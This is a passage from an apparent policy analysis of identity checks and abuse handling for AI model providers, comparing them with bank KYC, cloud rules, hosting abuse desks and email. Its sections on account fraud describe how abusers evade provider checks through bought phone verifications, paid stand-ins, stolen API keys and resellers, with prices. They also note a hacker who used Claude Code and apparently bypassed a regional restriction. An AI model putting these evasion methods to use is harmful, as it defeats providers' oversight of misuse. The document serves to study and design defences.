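1. It identifies the customer by collecting the company's name, address and taxpayer number and checking them against documents or databases.
2. It looks for the people behind the company, known as beneficial owners. These are anyone who owns at least 25% of it, plus one person who runs it.
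3. It asks what the account is for and rates the risk. A company that expects ten payments a month to a factory in Vietnam is easier to rate than one that can't explain its income.
4. It monitors the account. If the importer starts receiving hundreds of small cash deposits, software raises an alert and an employee investigates.
5. If the bank suspects a crime involving $5,000 or more, it sends a suspicious activity report to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit, normally within 30 days. It must not tell the customer.

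American law protects banks from civil claims over reporting a customer. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether a bank must have suspected the customer in good faith to be protected. Model providers have no protection as broad when they report a customer for fraud.

Banks owe these duties to the government. Courts have held that the Bank Secrecy Act does not let fraud victims sue a bank for careless checks, so a bank that breaks the rules faces regulators and prosecutors. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty to related crimes and agreed to pay about $3 billion. According to the Justice Department, the bank had left $18.3 trillion of customer activity unmonitored over about six years, a failure that made its identity checks much less useful.

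### What the checks have achieved

The most obvious measure of anti-money-laundering rules is how much criminal money authorities seize, and by that measure the results are poor. In a 2011 report on illicit financial flows, the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize or freeze less than 1%, and probably about 0.2%, of the criminal money laundered through the financial system. Europol's *Does crime still pay?* (2016) put the share of criminal profits that EU authorities finally confiscated at 1.1%. In a peer-reviewed 2020 article on anti-money-laundering policy, Ronald Pol calculated that compliance costs more than a hundred times what governments recover.

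These figures are uncertain because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. They also leave out crimes that the rules deterred and convictions that the reports helped to secure. The reports are useful to law enforcement, even if the authorities never recover most of the money. When the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies for a 2020 report, more than 70% of the staff who responded said they had used banks' reports in investigations.

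FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. A 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, found that law enforcement followed up on a median of about 4% of its members' reports. Banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, but Europol similarly found in 2017 that European authorities investigated only about 10% of reports further. Banks send so many reports because they risk a penalty for failing to send one and almost nothing for sending an unnecessary one.

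The costs are proportionally higher for small banks. In the 2020 report, the GAO examined 11 banks and found that compliance made up about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1% at the three largest. A small model provider would probably face the same disadvantage, since much of the cost of a checking system doesn't depend on how many customers it checks.

Customer checks can also lead banks to turn away innocent customers. In a 2018 GAO survey of banks near the Mexican border, an estimated 80% limited or refused accounts for types of customer they considered a high money-laundering risk. In its 2023 strategy on this practice, called de-risking, the Treasury identified profitability as the main cause. If a money-transfer shop brings in $2,000 a year but costs $3,000 in staff time to monitor, the bank has a reason to drop it even if it suspects no wrongdoing. An AI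 provider would lose even less revenue by dropping an API customer who spends $20 a month.

Beneficial ownership checks can also fail, because a company with genuine papers can still hide its owner. For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients. Nearly half of the replies included no request for proper identification.

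### The American proposal for cloud customers

Criminals and foreign spies often rent servers in the United States, attack from them and move to new ones when somebody notices. In response, the Commerce Department proposed a rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal covered American companies that rent out computing power, storage or networks on which customers can run their own software. It included free trials and American resellers, but not the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

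A provider would have had to collect the following from every customer:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses used to reach the account

Providers would then have had to verify the identity of foreign customers only. For companies, this included any foreign individual who owned at least 25% or exercised substantial control. Providers could choose their own methods, with or without documents, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They also needed a procedure for legitimate customers who failed the check and for people whose identities someone else had used. The department left out national identification numbers, which it considered unnecessary and too burdensome to verify.

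The proposal would also have required American providers to make their foreign resellers run the same checks, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. It would have let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts for particular foreign people or whole countries with a record of abuse. A provider with a good enough program against abuse could have applied for an exemption from the identity checks, which would have rewarded companies for dealing with misuse directly.

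The department had asked for views in 2021 and received 21 comments. Those that addressed customer verification generally supported it, but some predicted that capable attackers would evade the checks. Most wanted the department to weigh the costs, which they expected to be substantial. Commenters reported that providers usually asked for an email address and a payment method and had no common standard beyond that. Some also warned that the power to restrict accounts would drive foreign customers to foreign competitors.

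Evasion is an even more serious problem for a rule that requires identity checks only for foreigners. An attacker abroad has a reason to claim to be American, and the provider would have to detect the lie from an address, a payment card and an internet connection, all of which can be borrowed or bought. The Commerce Department itself asked whether this information would be enough to tell foreign customers from American ones.

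The proposal has apparently stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as not finalized, based on a copy from March 2025. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's 2026 summary of the department's trade-related rules, *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, does not mention it among the pending, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules, though the law firm's list is only a selection. In January 2025, President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal, the one that called for checks by foreign resellers and reports on AI training.

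Even if the department finished the rule, it would probably not cover an ordinary model API such as OpenAI's. The definition requires that customers can run software they choose, whereas an API customer sends text to a model the provider has chosen. The rule would cover a company that rents out servers for running an openly released model.

### What model providers ask for

OpenAI began asking organizations for identification in April 2025, and verified organizations gained access to advanced models and additional features, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). Under its current rules, described in *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI may verify a business, a person's identity or both, depending on the product. A business may have to supply its registration number, official documents and a description of its intended use. A person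 needs a physical government ID from a supported country and sometimes a selfie. Each person can verify only one account or organization. Anyone who fails verification keeps the access they already have.

The description of intended use resembles the third step in a bank's procedure, and it would help the provider notice if a tutoring company's account started producing malware. But it can't cover every future use. Williams and colleagues point out that a model's original developer is unlikely to foresee every risk that later modifications create, and a customer's plans for an ordinary app can also change.

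Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "a few use cases". Anthropic may ask a customer for ID when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of a routine check. Businesses also give their legal name, address and registration number. In June 2026 a company spokesperson described a narrower use of ID checks, according to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026). The checks would apply to a small number of accounts that Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let those users appeal. Anthropic's own page covers more situations and is the better guide to what customers may face.

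Google's published account rules are much lighter. A developer needs a Google account to get a key for its Gemini models. Google's *Verify your account* says that each phone number can be used to create only a limited number of accounts, and suggests that someone who reaches the limit use a friend's or relative's number. The phone number on an account therefore does not establish who holds it. Paying customers also give billing details.

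The strictest checks apply to cybersecurity capabilities, which can help attackers as well as defenders find flaws in computer systems. OpenAI launched a program for vetted security workers in February 2026, announcing it in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and had made them a more permissive version of its model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do toward verifying who uses them. A successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, went into limited preview in May, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).

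Anthropic expanded a similar program in October 2026. According to the newsletter writer Maureen Avis, in *Papers at the Front Door* (2026), Anthropic's everyday models block most security work, and organizations that need more access can apply for one of three tiers. Anthropic verifies every applicant and retains their data to look for misuse. It reviews top-tier applications with the US government.

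Tiered identity checks avoid the worst feature of bank KYC, which is that it applies to nearly every customer regardless of risk. Most API users can write code or summarize documents without showing a passport, while the checks apply to scarce capabilities, where refusing a customer matters most.

### What a false account costs

Some abusers will get past any check, so its value depends partly on how much it costs them. There is good evidence for one of the simplest checks, in which the customer types in a code sent by text message. For *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (2014), Thomas and colleagues bought 4,695 phone-verified Google accounts from underground sellers over several months and examined 300,000 that Google had disabled for abuse.

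Phone verification made accounts 10 to 100 times more expensive. The slides for *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse* list a thousand unverified accounts at $5 for Mail.ru and $8 for Yahoo, and a thousand verified Google accounts at $85 to $500. Sellers delivered the first batch of 2,217 accounts within two days, and every account worked. Google disabled 68% of them within a month. At that rate, each account that lasted the month cost about 27 cents at the lowest price and $1.56 at the highest.

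Sellers of verified Google accounts had found a cheap source of phone numbers. A free texting service gave a new number to anyone who solved a CAPTCHA, the puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. With that number, a seller could claim five Google Voice numbers, each of which could verify five Google accounts. One puzzle therefore led to 25 accounts, and paid solvers charged 70 cents per thousand puzzles. Over one period of about three months, this method accounted for 60–80% of the verified accounts that Google disabled. The market price of a verified account fell by 30–40%.

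Google then blocked numbers obtained this way and allowed other internet-based numbers to verify only one account each. Account prices returned to their earlier level. But when the researchers bought another 2,478 accounts that April, the sellers still delivered. The sellers had largely abandoned the phone carrier used for 80% of the earlier accounts and switched to others, including some internet phone services the researchers had not seen before.

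Google also de-risked some ordinary carriers in India and Indonesia, much as banks do with money-transfer shops, by allowing only one account per number. On the Indian carriers that abusers used most, about 98% of the people verifying accounts were legitimate, and many of them presumably didn't know why Google had imposed the limit.

The trade has survived the decade since. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what sellers charge to receive a verification text for a fake account. The paper behind it, *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. In the year to July 2025, the average price of one text varied widely between countries:

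| Country of the phone number | Average price per verification |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The Cambridge researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID to buy them. Quality also varies by seller. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. Numbers on physical SIM cards work better because platforms struggle to tell them from ordinary customers' numbers.

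Japan's rules do little to protect a service that also accepts British phone numbers, because a buyer can use numbers from whichever accepted country is cheapest. A model provider that accepts passports from 100 countries has the same problem, because abusers will look for the country whose documents are easiest to forge, borrow or buy. Neither study priced accounts that had passed a passport and selfie check. Such accounts should cost much more than ten cents, partly because OpenAI lets each person verify only once, but someone short of money may well take the check for a buyer in return for payment.

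Whether a higher price deters anyone depends on what an account earns before the provider closes it. Suppose a spammer makes $2 from each account. A check that costs him $5 per account makes spamming unprofitable, but one that costs 10 cents doesn't. If the provider closes accounts faster and his earnings fall to 5 cents, even the 10-cent check is enough to deter him. A ransomware gang that needs one good account for a week and hopes to make a million dollars will pay $500 for it. Identity checks are therefore best at stopping high-volume, low-value abuse, and they depend on the provider finding and closing bad accounts quickly. They work less well against the serious attackers that providers' strictest tiers are meant to stop.

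### How identity checks work against each kind of abuse

Identity checks help most when the account holder is the abuser. They give the police a name, make it harder for a banned customer to return and probably deter people who would misbehave only anonymously. They can also help a provider link accounts that share an owner, which is useful against networks of fraudulent accounts.

Avis doubts that a register of AI users would catch serious criminals. Her example is a hacker who stole data on about 68,000 people from seven South Korean financial firms in 2026, using an open-source attack tool and Anthropic's Claude Code. The security company CrowdStrike traced him through folders he had left open on the internet, which contained his AI chat histories. It has moderate confidence that he may be a 26-year-old in China's Guangdong province. Avis argues that a register would not have done better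 at tracing him.

She is right about this hacker, but he was unusually careless. A register would be more useful against someone who closes his folders but doesn't know where to buy a false identity. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, so if CrowdStrike's guess is correct, the hacker also got past the company's regional restriction.

When someone abuses a model through a developer's app, the provider's identity check covers only the developer. The check can still be worthwhile, because a developer who has given a real name and company number has more to lose by ignoring a warning. A provider could also require every app to verify its users' identities, which would be excessive for a tutoring app but more reasonable for one that sells tools for breaking into networks.

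Identity checks do little against stolen API keys, and stricter checks may encourage theft, because a stolen verified account is worth more when such accounts are harder to create. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that, to protect its most sensitive accounts, OpenAI has required individual members of its cybersecurity program to log in with a hardware-backed passkey since September 1, 2026. Such a passkey is much harder to steal than a password, and members who don't comply go back to ordinary access. The requirement protects a person's login but not an API key, since software on a server sends the requests and no one is present to confirm each one with a device.

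Resellers can pass an identity check themselves and then sell access to people who could not. OpenAI has tightened its rules for resellers that operate openly. Since November 20, 2026, companies that give other people direct access to its models, including routers and gateways, have needed its approval. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that they must also meet OpenAI's safeguard requirements and investigate suspected violations. An app that only uses a model for its own features doesn't need approval for that reason alone, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026).

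This puts the duty on the business that can see the end customer, much as the cloud proposal would have done with foreign resellers. It should also make hidden resale easier to recognize, since a company that pools many people's requests without approval now breaks a specific rule. But a shadow reseller will not apply for approval, so OpenAI still has to detect it from its traffic.

Anthropic's policy excludes companies based in regions it does not support. Since November 12, Anthropic has said explicitly that this includes businesses elsewhere if people or organizations in those regions control them or own a majority stake. The cloud proposal would have covered anyone with a 25% stake. A lower threshold finds more hidden owners but means investigating many more ordinary investors, and neither threshold helps if the owner has registered the stake in someone else's name.

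### Privacy, anonymity and people without papers

Identity checks create collections of passport and face images that attackers can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that attackers who broke into a contractor's systems might have seen the ID photographs of about 70,000 users. Many had submitted them to appeal decisions about their age. People who send Anthropic a passport to appeal after their account is flagged take a similar risk.

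Anthropic replies that its contractor, Persona, holds the images and may use them only for verification and preventing fraud. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example during an appeal, but does not copy them or use them to train models. These limits are useful, but they don't remove the risk of a breach at Persona. SC Media reports that users have objected to Persona's data retention policies and to its links with Peter Thiel, who has invested in both Persona and Anthropic.

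Anonymity matters more for AI than for most bank accounts. People ask models about their illnesses, their marriages and their employers' crimes. A dissident may reasonably fear that a government will demand the name behind a conversation, and promises not to share data usually make an exception for valid legal orders, as Anthropic's does. A provider can reduce the risk by separating identity records from conversations and deleting what it no longer needs. It could also accept a credential that proves a person is real and has not already registered, without revealing a name. This would limit repeat accounts but be of little use to the police. The Commerce Department asked for comments on such privacy-protecting methods.

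The World Bank has estimated that roughly 800 million people worldwide lack official identification. Others have identification that providers reject, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic accepts mobile driver's licenses or other digital IDs. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a solo developer describes submitting a Taiwanese identity card in Chinese for an account whose details were in English. The system reported a mismatch and didn't let the developer try again with a passport. Replies to a support ticket seemed automated. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but a language difference between an ID and an account is common enough that other users have probably had the same problem.

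OpenAI's rules make such mistakes hard to correct. Nobody can manually override a verification result, and the company won't give details about a decision, though some customers can retry or appeal. A separate help page, *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*, says the company can make no exceptions to the process. Anthropic allows several attempts and then lets people ask its staff to look at the problem. The cloud proposal would have required a remedy for legitimate customers who failed a check, and there is little reason for a model provider to offer less.

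The best reply to these objections is that most people never have to prove their identity. A person who fails OpenAI's check keeps their existing access, and losing a specialized hacking model is a smaller hardship than losing a bank account. That reply weakens as the checks spread. Avis worries that voluntary schemes become a condition of entry, and an ordinary developer may need next year the features that providers reserve for verified customers today in order to compete. For those features, a provider could accept other evidence, such as a university or employer vouching for the applicant, or a long record of harmless use. Both can be abused, as passports can, but they would let in people whom the present checks exclude for reasons unrelated to risk.

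## How web hosting companies respond to abuse reports

Web hosts mostly learn about abusive accounts from outsiders. People who notice a customer's server sending spam, storing stolen passwords or displaying fake bank pages complain to an address that usually starts with "abuse@". The staff and systems that handle these complaints make up the host's abuse desk. For most kinds of complaint, hosts have largely decided for themselves how much to do. Model providers are in a similar position today, so the hosts' record gives some idea of what to expect from them.

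### From complaint to termination

Suppose criminals break into a bakery's website and add a page that imitates a bank's login screen. The bank finds the page and emails the bakery's host. M3AAWG's *Anti-Abuse Best Common Practices for Hosting and Cloud Service Providers* (2015), guidance from an industry group that fights spam and other network abuse, recommends roughly these steps:

1. The host acknowledges the complaint automatically and gives it a ticket number.
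2. The abuse desk ranks it by seriousness.
3. Somebody confirms that the complaint is valid.
4. The host tells the bakery what is wrong, how to fix it and which of the host's terms it has broken.
5. The bakery gets some time to fix the problem.
6. The host checks that the page has gone, closes the ticket and, if necessary, tells the bank.

If the bakery doesn't respond, the host can suspend the whole site or turn off one function, such as sending email. If the abuse continues and the bakery still doesn't respond, the host should end the contract and give the bakery a deadline to retrieve its data. M3AAWG suggests weighing the number and type of violations and how quickly the customer dealt with them. It also lists account size and how long the customer has been with the host, so a host could be more patient with customers who pay more.

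It makes sense to warn the bakery, because it is a victim. A customer who opened an account to commit crimes should get no warning and no chance to retrieve data. Such customers often expect to lose the account anyway. Spamhaus' *How hosting providers can battle fraudulent sign-ups* (2012) describes them choosing cheap hosting with automated sign-up and usually paying with stolen cards or hijacked PayPal accounts. A model provider also has to decide whether it is dealing with a careless developer or a fraudster before it warns the customer, because a warning gives a fraudster time to prepare another account.

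M3AAWG ranks complaints on five priority levels. CSAM comes first, followed by denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic, and the servers that control botnets, or networks of hijacked computers. Phishing and malware rank in the middle, spam is low, and port scanning, which means probing other people's computers for openings, is very low. Copyright complaints are usually high or medium priority in North America because of the DMCA's safe harbor, and may be lower in Europe. An American host may therefore deal with a pirated film before a page that steals bank passwords, because the ranking reflects the host's legal risk as well as the harm to victims.

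Abuse desks have long been understaffed. MAAWG's *Abuse Desk Common Practices* (2007) reports that they rarely had enough people to handle the thousands of complaints that arrived each day. Most MAAWG members thought the best way to persuade management to hire more was to show how much revenue the company was losing to unhandled abuse.

### Nine years of one host's records

When a phishing page stays online after a complaint, outsiders usually can't tell whether the host ignored the complaint or passed it to a customer who ignored it. *Tickets to Hide* (Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2026) draws on a hosting company's internal records, which Dutch financial investigators copied during a raid in September 2020. The company, which the researchers don't name, had appeared on lists of the worst hosts since the early 2010s. The researchers examined 1.3 million abuse reports, with personal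 details removed, that the company had received since August 2011. They then searched for messages in which the company told a customer about a complaint.

Only 2.6% of the reports led to such a message. Copyright accounted for 77% of all reports, and among the other reports the rate was 9.7%. The table compares the company's behavior with M3AAWG's priorities and leaves out reports the researchers could not categorize.

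| Type of abuse | M3AAWG priority | Reports received | Led to a customer notice | Median time to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM and other harmful content | Critical | 9,247 | 45.6% | 0 hours |
| Botnet controllers, denial-of-service attacks | High | 9,480 | 11.1% | 28 hours |
| Malware, phishing, password guessing | Medium | 146,572 | 8.6% | 68 hours |
| Spam | Low | 40,118 | 19.0% | 34 hours |
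| Port scanning, comment spam | Very low | 68,546 | 3.9% | 47 hours |
| Copyright and trademark | Varies | 1,000,730 | 0.4% | 124 hours |

Notifying the customer is a low standard, since it means only that the company passed on the complaint. The researchers found that the company terminated four customers for abuse in nine years, all for denial-of-service attacks and none for CSAM. One customer's image-hosting sites drew 585 CSAM reports in four years. In most cases the company sent a notice and the customer acted quickly, but the reports kept coming until law enforcement forced the company to shut down one of the sites.

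The rates probably make the company look more negligent than it was, because many reports were repeats. One automated system sent the same complaint every 15 seconds, and the company didn't need to answer each copy. Bijmans and colleagues partly allowed for this by treating a notice as an answer to every unanswered report about the same internet address in the previous two weeks. When a match was uncertain, they decided in the company's favor. The 2.6% figure is therefore rough, and the differences between reporters are more informative.

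### The reporters it could not ignore

M3AAWG gives spam a low priority, yet this company forwarded spam complaints more than twice as often as complaints about phishing and malware. It did so because of Spamhaus, which publishes lists of internet addresses that send spam. Email services use these lists to reject messages. If a host leaves a spammer online, Spamhaus can extend the listing from one address to its neighbors and eventually to the host's whole network.

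That happened to this company in 2011. An employee told the customer responsible that "we didn't care" when Spamhaus listed his addresses, but that it had now listed the entire network and thousands of people couldn't send email. Over the nine years, the company notified customers about 60% of Spamhaus's spam reports and 84% of its reports about botnet controllers. Customers had six hours to fix a botnet controller problem before an automatic suspension.

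Other reporters with some power over the host also got results. Level 3, a network company that exchanged traffic with the host and could have cut the connection, prompted 93 customer notices. BREIN, a Dutch anti-piracy group, could take the host to court, so the host gave customers 12 to 24 hours to act on its complaints. But NetResult, an anti-piracy firm that relied on American-style copyright notices, sent 126,085 reports that led to only four customer notices. When a customer asked whether the DMCA, the American copyright law, would be a problem for his sports streams, the host replied that it was not in the United States.

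The company needed no outside pressure to deal with denial-of-service attacks, because they clogged its own network. Its monitoring system often detected them before anyone complained, and staff could slow the customer's connection.

For CSAM, the notice rate rose to 66% in 2019 and 85% in 2020, while the Dutch justice ministry was pressing hosts to act. The company also opened a website for takedown requests, and 94% of the reports submitted there led to a swift notice. The website's effect is hard to separate from that of the government pressure, which probably led the company to build it.

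Ordinary people and automated tools had much less success. Fail2Ban, a program that blocks repeated failed logins and can email a complaint about them, generated at least 57,562 reports, which rarely led to anything. One operator of decoy servers complained 30,467 times about comment spam and never got a response.

Pressure sometimes led the company to avoid the consequences of abuse without stopping it. When Spamhaus blocked customers' addresses, staff offered to relay their email through addresses it had not blocked. After repeated complaints from the English Premier League, staff asked a customer for permission to move his server to a "more offshore" address, a practice they had to reconsider when the League took legal action. From 2015 the company asked customers who streamed copyrighted material to put a complaint tool on their own websites. Complaints to the company then fell sharply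 because they went directly to the customers. A regulator who measured abuse by counting complaints to the company would have recorded a sharp drop, even if the amount of piracy had not changed.

### How unusual was this company?

Police and security researchers have called the company a "bulletproof" host, meaning one that deliberately ignores complaints. Criminals value such hosts for keeping their servers online. Bijmans and colleagues think the label implies an intention that outsiders can't observe. They compared the company's use of internet addresses with that of three other badly regarded hosts and three reputable ones. Several supposed warning signs, such as announcing addresses for only a short time, appeared in both groups. But the badly regarded hosts added and removed more addresses from year to year, perhaps to escape blocklists.

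The researchers conclude from the internal records that the company did the minimum needed to protect its business and had not set out to help criminals. That conclusion seems generous in places. In December 2014 the company told a reseller that none of his servers had legal content and that he was selling bulletproof hosting himself. It took the servers offline, but after the reseller asked to settle the matter, business continued as usual. Under the aiding and abetting test in *Taamneh*, such knowledge about a particular customer would be much more damaging than a general reputation for tolerating abuse.

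The researchers warn against applying this company's rates to hosts in general. Investigators seized the records because they already suspected the company. Its customers included many who streamed sports without permission, as well as resellers who attracted complaints. Fewer than five employees dealt with customers.

Other hosts often do better, though they vary widely. abuse.ch's *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018) covers 38,924 automated reports about websites spreading malware. The average site went offline just over three days after the report. Of more than 600 hosts, 16% averaged under six hours, while the slowest took nearly 20 days. These averages leave out sites that were still online, some after more than three months, so the real delay was longer. Three days is too slow for malware that criminals advertise in a burst of emails, since most people who click will do so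 early. Scam letters and malware written with a model can do their damage just as quickly.

Some reports never reached anybody. abuse.ch found abuse mailboxes that didn't exist or were full. Other hosts' spam filters rejected malware reports because of the malicious links they had to include. Some hosts accepted messages only from their own customers. A model provider could easily make the same mistake by putting its complaint form behind a customer login, since most scam victims don't have an account.

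### Does it matter who sends the report?

M3AAWG advises hosts to take a report's source into account when setting priorities and to consider designating trusted reporters, an idea the EU has since written into law for online platforms. *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup* (Cetin, Jhaveri and colleagues, 2015) tested whether it matters who sends a report. The researchers randomly assigned 486 websites infected by the Asprox botnet to four groups. About half the sites got no notice. For the rest, the researchers emailed the host and the site's owner from one of three senders: an unknown individual with a Gmail address, Delft University of Technology, or StopBadware, an established anti-malware nonprofit. The notices differed only in the sender's address and in a link to cleanup advice on a website matching the sender.

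The infections came in two waves. The share of sites that were clean after 16 days was as follows:

| Sender | December 2014 wave (77 sites) | January 2015 wave (409 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | 35% | 26% |
| Unknown individual | 70% | 49% |
| University | 65% | 44% |
| StopBadware | 81% | 48% |

A notice from any of the three senders nearly doubled the chance of a cleanup, and the differences between senders were not statistically significant. StopBadware did best in December, but that wave had only about 20 sites per sender. The January results are more convincing because that wave had about 60 sites per sender and the three rates were very close. In the 2016 journal version, the researchers acknowledge that neither wave alone was as large as their plan required. Spam filters also sometimes caught the university's and StopBadware's emails while letting the Gmail ones through, which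 could have hidden a small advantage for the better-known senders.

At the Dutch host, by contrast, the reporter's identity seemed to matter a great deal. The two findings can both be right, because Cetin and colleagues changed the sender and kept the evidence the same, while Spamhaus and a Fail2Ban user differ in almost everything, including what they report, how well they document it and what they can do to a host that ignores them. None of the senders in the trial threatened consequences or had a history of regular reports to these hosts. The researchers say that a reputation built over time, or through personal contacts, might still matter.

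The customers also differed. Most of the sites in the trial belonged to hacking victims, who would presumably be glad to get rid of the malware. Many of the Dutch company's customers made money from the activity people complained about.

The most likely explanation is that hosts respond much more to reporters who can hurt their business than to reporters who only have a good reputation. The Dutch records support this. The British and Dutch hotlines for CSAM are about as reputable as reporters can be, yet the company passed on only 16% and 24% of their reports. It passed on 72% of the reports from Netcraft, a company that gets phishing pages removed. Netcraft checks its reports carefully, supplies detailed evidence and keeps watching the page until it disappears, which may explain its success.

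No obvious equivalent of Spamhaus exists for model providers. An email service can refuse messages from a bad host's addresses, but the recipient of a scam letter can't tell which company's model wrote it. Publicity might be a partial substitute. Cetin and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers published rankings of the networks that sent the most spam, and spam from the networks in the published group fell by 15.9%. In another comparison, servers controlling the ZeuS malware went offline 2.8 times faster if they appeared on a public list rather than a private one, although the two kinds of list may have covered different kinds of server. Both results depended on outsiders being able to trace the abuse to a company, which is harder with a model's output.

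### Evidence that a host can check

The content of a report has a clearer effect on cleanup than its sender. Vasek and Moore (2012), in *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, studied websites that members of the public had reported to StopBadware in the fall of 2011. Within a day of a detailed notice, 32% of the sites were clean, compared with 13% when nobody got a notice. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. Notices with a minimal description worked about as well as sending nothing. A second notice from another source didn't help either.

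Detail matters partly because attackers hide their malware. In the December wave of the Asprox trial, an infected site delivered its malware once to a visitor using Internet Explorer, then showed that visitor an error message. A hosting company employee who used another browser, or who checked the page twice, might reasonably have concluded the complaint was wrong. The notices therefore gave the exact address, the time of detection, a description of the malware and the browser needed to see it. The January infections were harder to verify, and Cetin and colleagues think this explains the lower cleanup rates.

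A model provider can't check a complaint by visiting a page, as a web host can, so it depends even more on what the victim sends. A complaint like "Your AI is helping scammers" gives the provider's abuse desk nothing to search for in its logs.

Requiring evidence also protects innocent customers. Cetin and colleagues recount a study by Canali and colleagues, who rented web space, broke into their own sites and reported them to the hosts 25 days later. About half of the hosts took action, usually by suspending the account. The researchers also sent false reports, and 3 of 22 hosts suspended an account without real evidence against it. The sample is small, but even a few hosts like these could help someone take a competitor offline.

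Hosting companies also receive abuse reports in bulk. Between 2010 and 2015, StopBadware sent 41 hosting organizations lists of infected pages on their networks, covering more than 28,000 web addresses. In *Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers*, Vasek, Weeden and Moore (2016) found that sharing the lists led to immediate cleanups and made the listed pages less likely to be infected again. Infections that had already lasted a long time took much longer to remove.

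The lists had less effect on how the hosts dealt with malware afterwards. According to the researchers' slides, 13 networks improved, 3 got worse, and the effect on 17 was unclear. These hosts had asked for the data, so they were probably more willing than average to use it. If one delivery of data didn't reliably help even these hosts improve, a model provider that receives one list of stolen API keys will probably need another the next month.

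### Cheap accounts and the customer's responsibility

Most staff interviewed in 2025 at 24 hosting and web development businesses said they acted promptly on reports of phishing, malware and illegal content. They were much less willing to deal with the outdated software that lets attackers in. They considered hosts responsible for servers and customers for their own websites, so they forwarded these reports and often did nothing more.

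Some hosts didn't repair hacked websites, partly because a customer who pays a few dollars a month doesn't cover the cost of the work. One employee's unit had about 50 people to serve hundreds of thousands of customers. Repairs are also risky, because an employee who changes unfamiliar code can break the site, and the host may then be responsible for the damage. Other hosts did help, either on principle or because fixing a site was cheaper than answering its owner's calls.

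The interviewees generally said that technical evidence mattered more than who had sent it, which is consistent with the randomized trial. But they were describing their own employers, and "promptly" may mean different things to a host and a victim. Most were in Europe, and some of their employers had fewer than ten employees.

The hosts have a point about responsibility. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (2017), a study of 1,259 companies that put many customers on the same server, says that customers' security practices limit what a host can prevent, but that hosts have more control over this kind of server than over one the customer runs. Hosts with the same problem can get very different results. In the Asprox trial, all 14 infected sites on InMotion's networks, including some for which nobody sent a notice, were clean within 16 days, but only about a fifth of OVH's 38 were. These numbers are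 small, but they suggest that a host's policies make a considerable difference.

Forwarding a complaint to the customer takes the host little effort, but the customer often never sees it or doesn't know what to do with it. The trial sent 240 notices to website owners, and 173 bounced, mostly because the standard abuse address didn't exist. Only one notice to a host bounced. Owners who opened the cleanup advice did no better than those who didn't. Hosts that opened the advice cleaned up more sites in the first three days, though the difference over the full 16 days was not statistically significant.

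Developers who use a model provider's API should usually have more technical skill than a web host's small-business customers, such as a bakery, since they have at least built an app. The provider can reasonably expect them to block an abusive user or fix a poorly protected login. It has less excuse than a host for treating the content as the customer's problem, because its own model may have written it.

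Resellers make it even less certain that a complaint will reach someone who can act. M3AAWG warns that resellers can sell to other resellers, and that each extra company may delay the response. At the Dutch host, one reseller said it couldn't control every client and hadn't noticed the recent reports. Another never lost its account despite more than 18,000 reports of malware, phishing and similar attacks. When a reseller doesn't answer, a host can at least switch off the server hosting the phishing page. A model provider needs safety identifiers to single out one of the reseller's customers.

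## How email services police senders and one another

When a web host ignores complaints about a phishing page, the page usually stays online. Email gives outsiders more power, because a message arrives only if the recipient's mailbox provider accepts it. A provider such as Gmail or Yahoo can delay a message, file it as spam or refuse it without having to show that the sender broke any law. In the United States, Section 230(c)(2) gives providers some legal protection when they block objectionable material in good faith.

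The mailbox provider also has a stronger motive to stop scams than the sender's email service, because its own users receive them and complain, while the sender's service earns money from the sender. Mailbox providers have therefore set most of the rules, and senders follow them so that their mail arrives. The blocklists that worried the Dutch host are one form of this pressure.

### How a mailbox provider decides whom to trust

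Suppose a museum sends its newsletter through an outside email service. Anyone can type the museum's address into the "From" line of an email, so Gmail first needs to know whether the message really came from the museum. It uses three checks, all based on records that the museum publishes for its domain name:

- **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) is a list of the servers that may send the museum's mail. Gmail looks up whether the message came from one of them.
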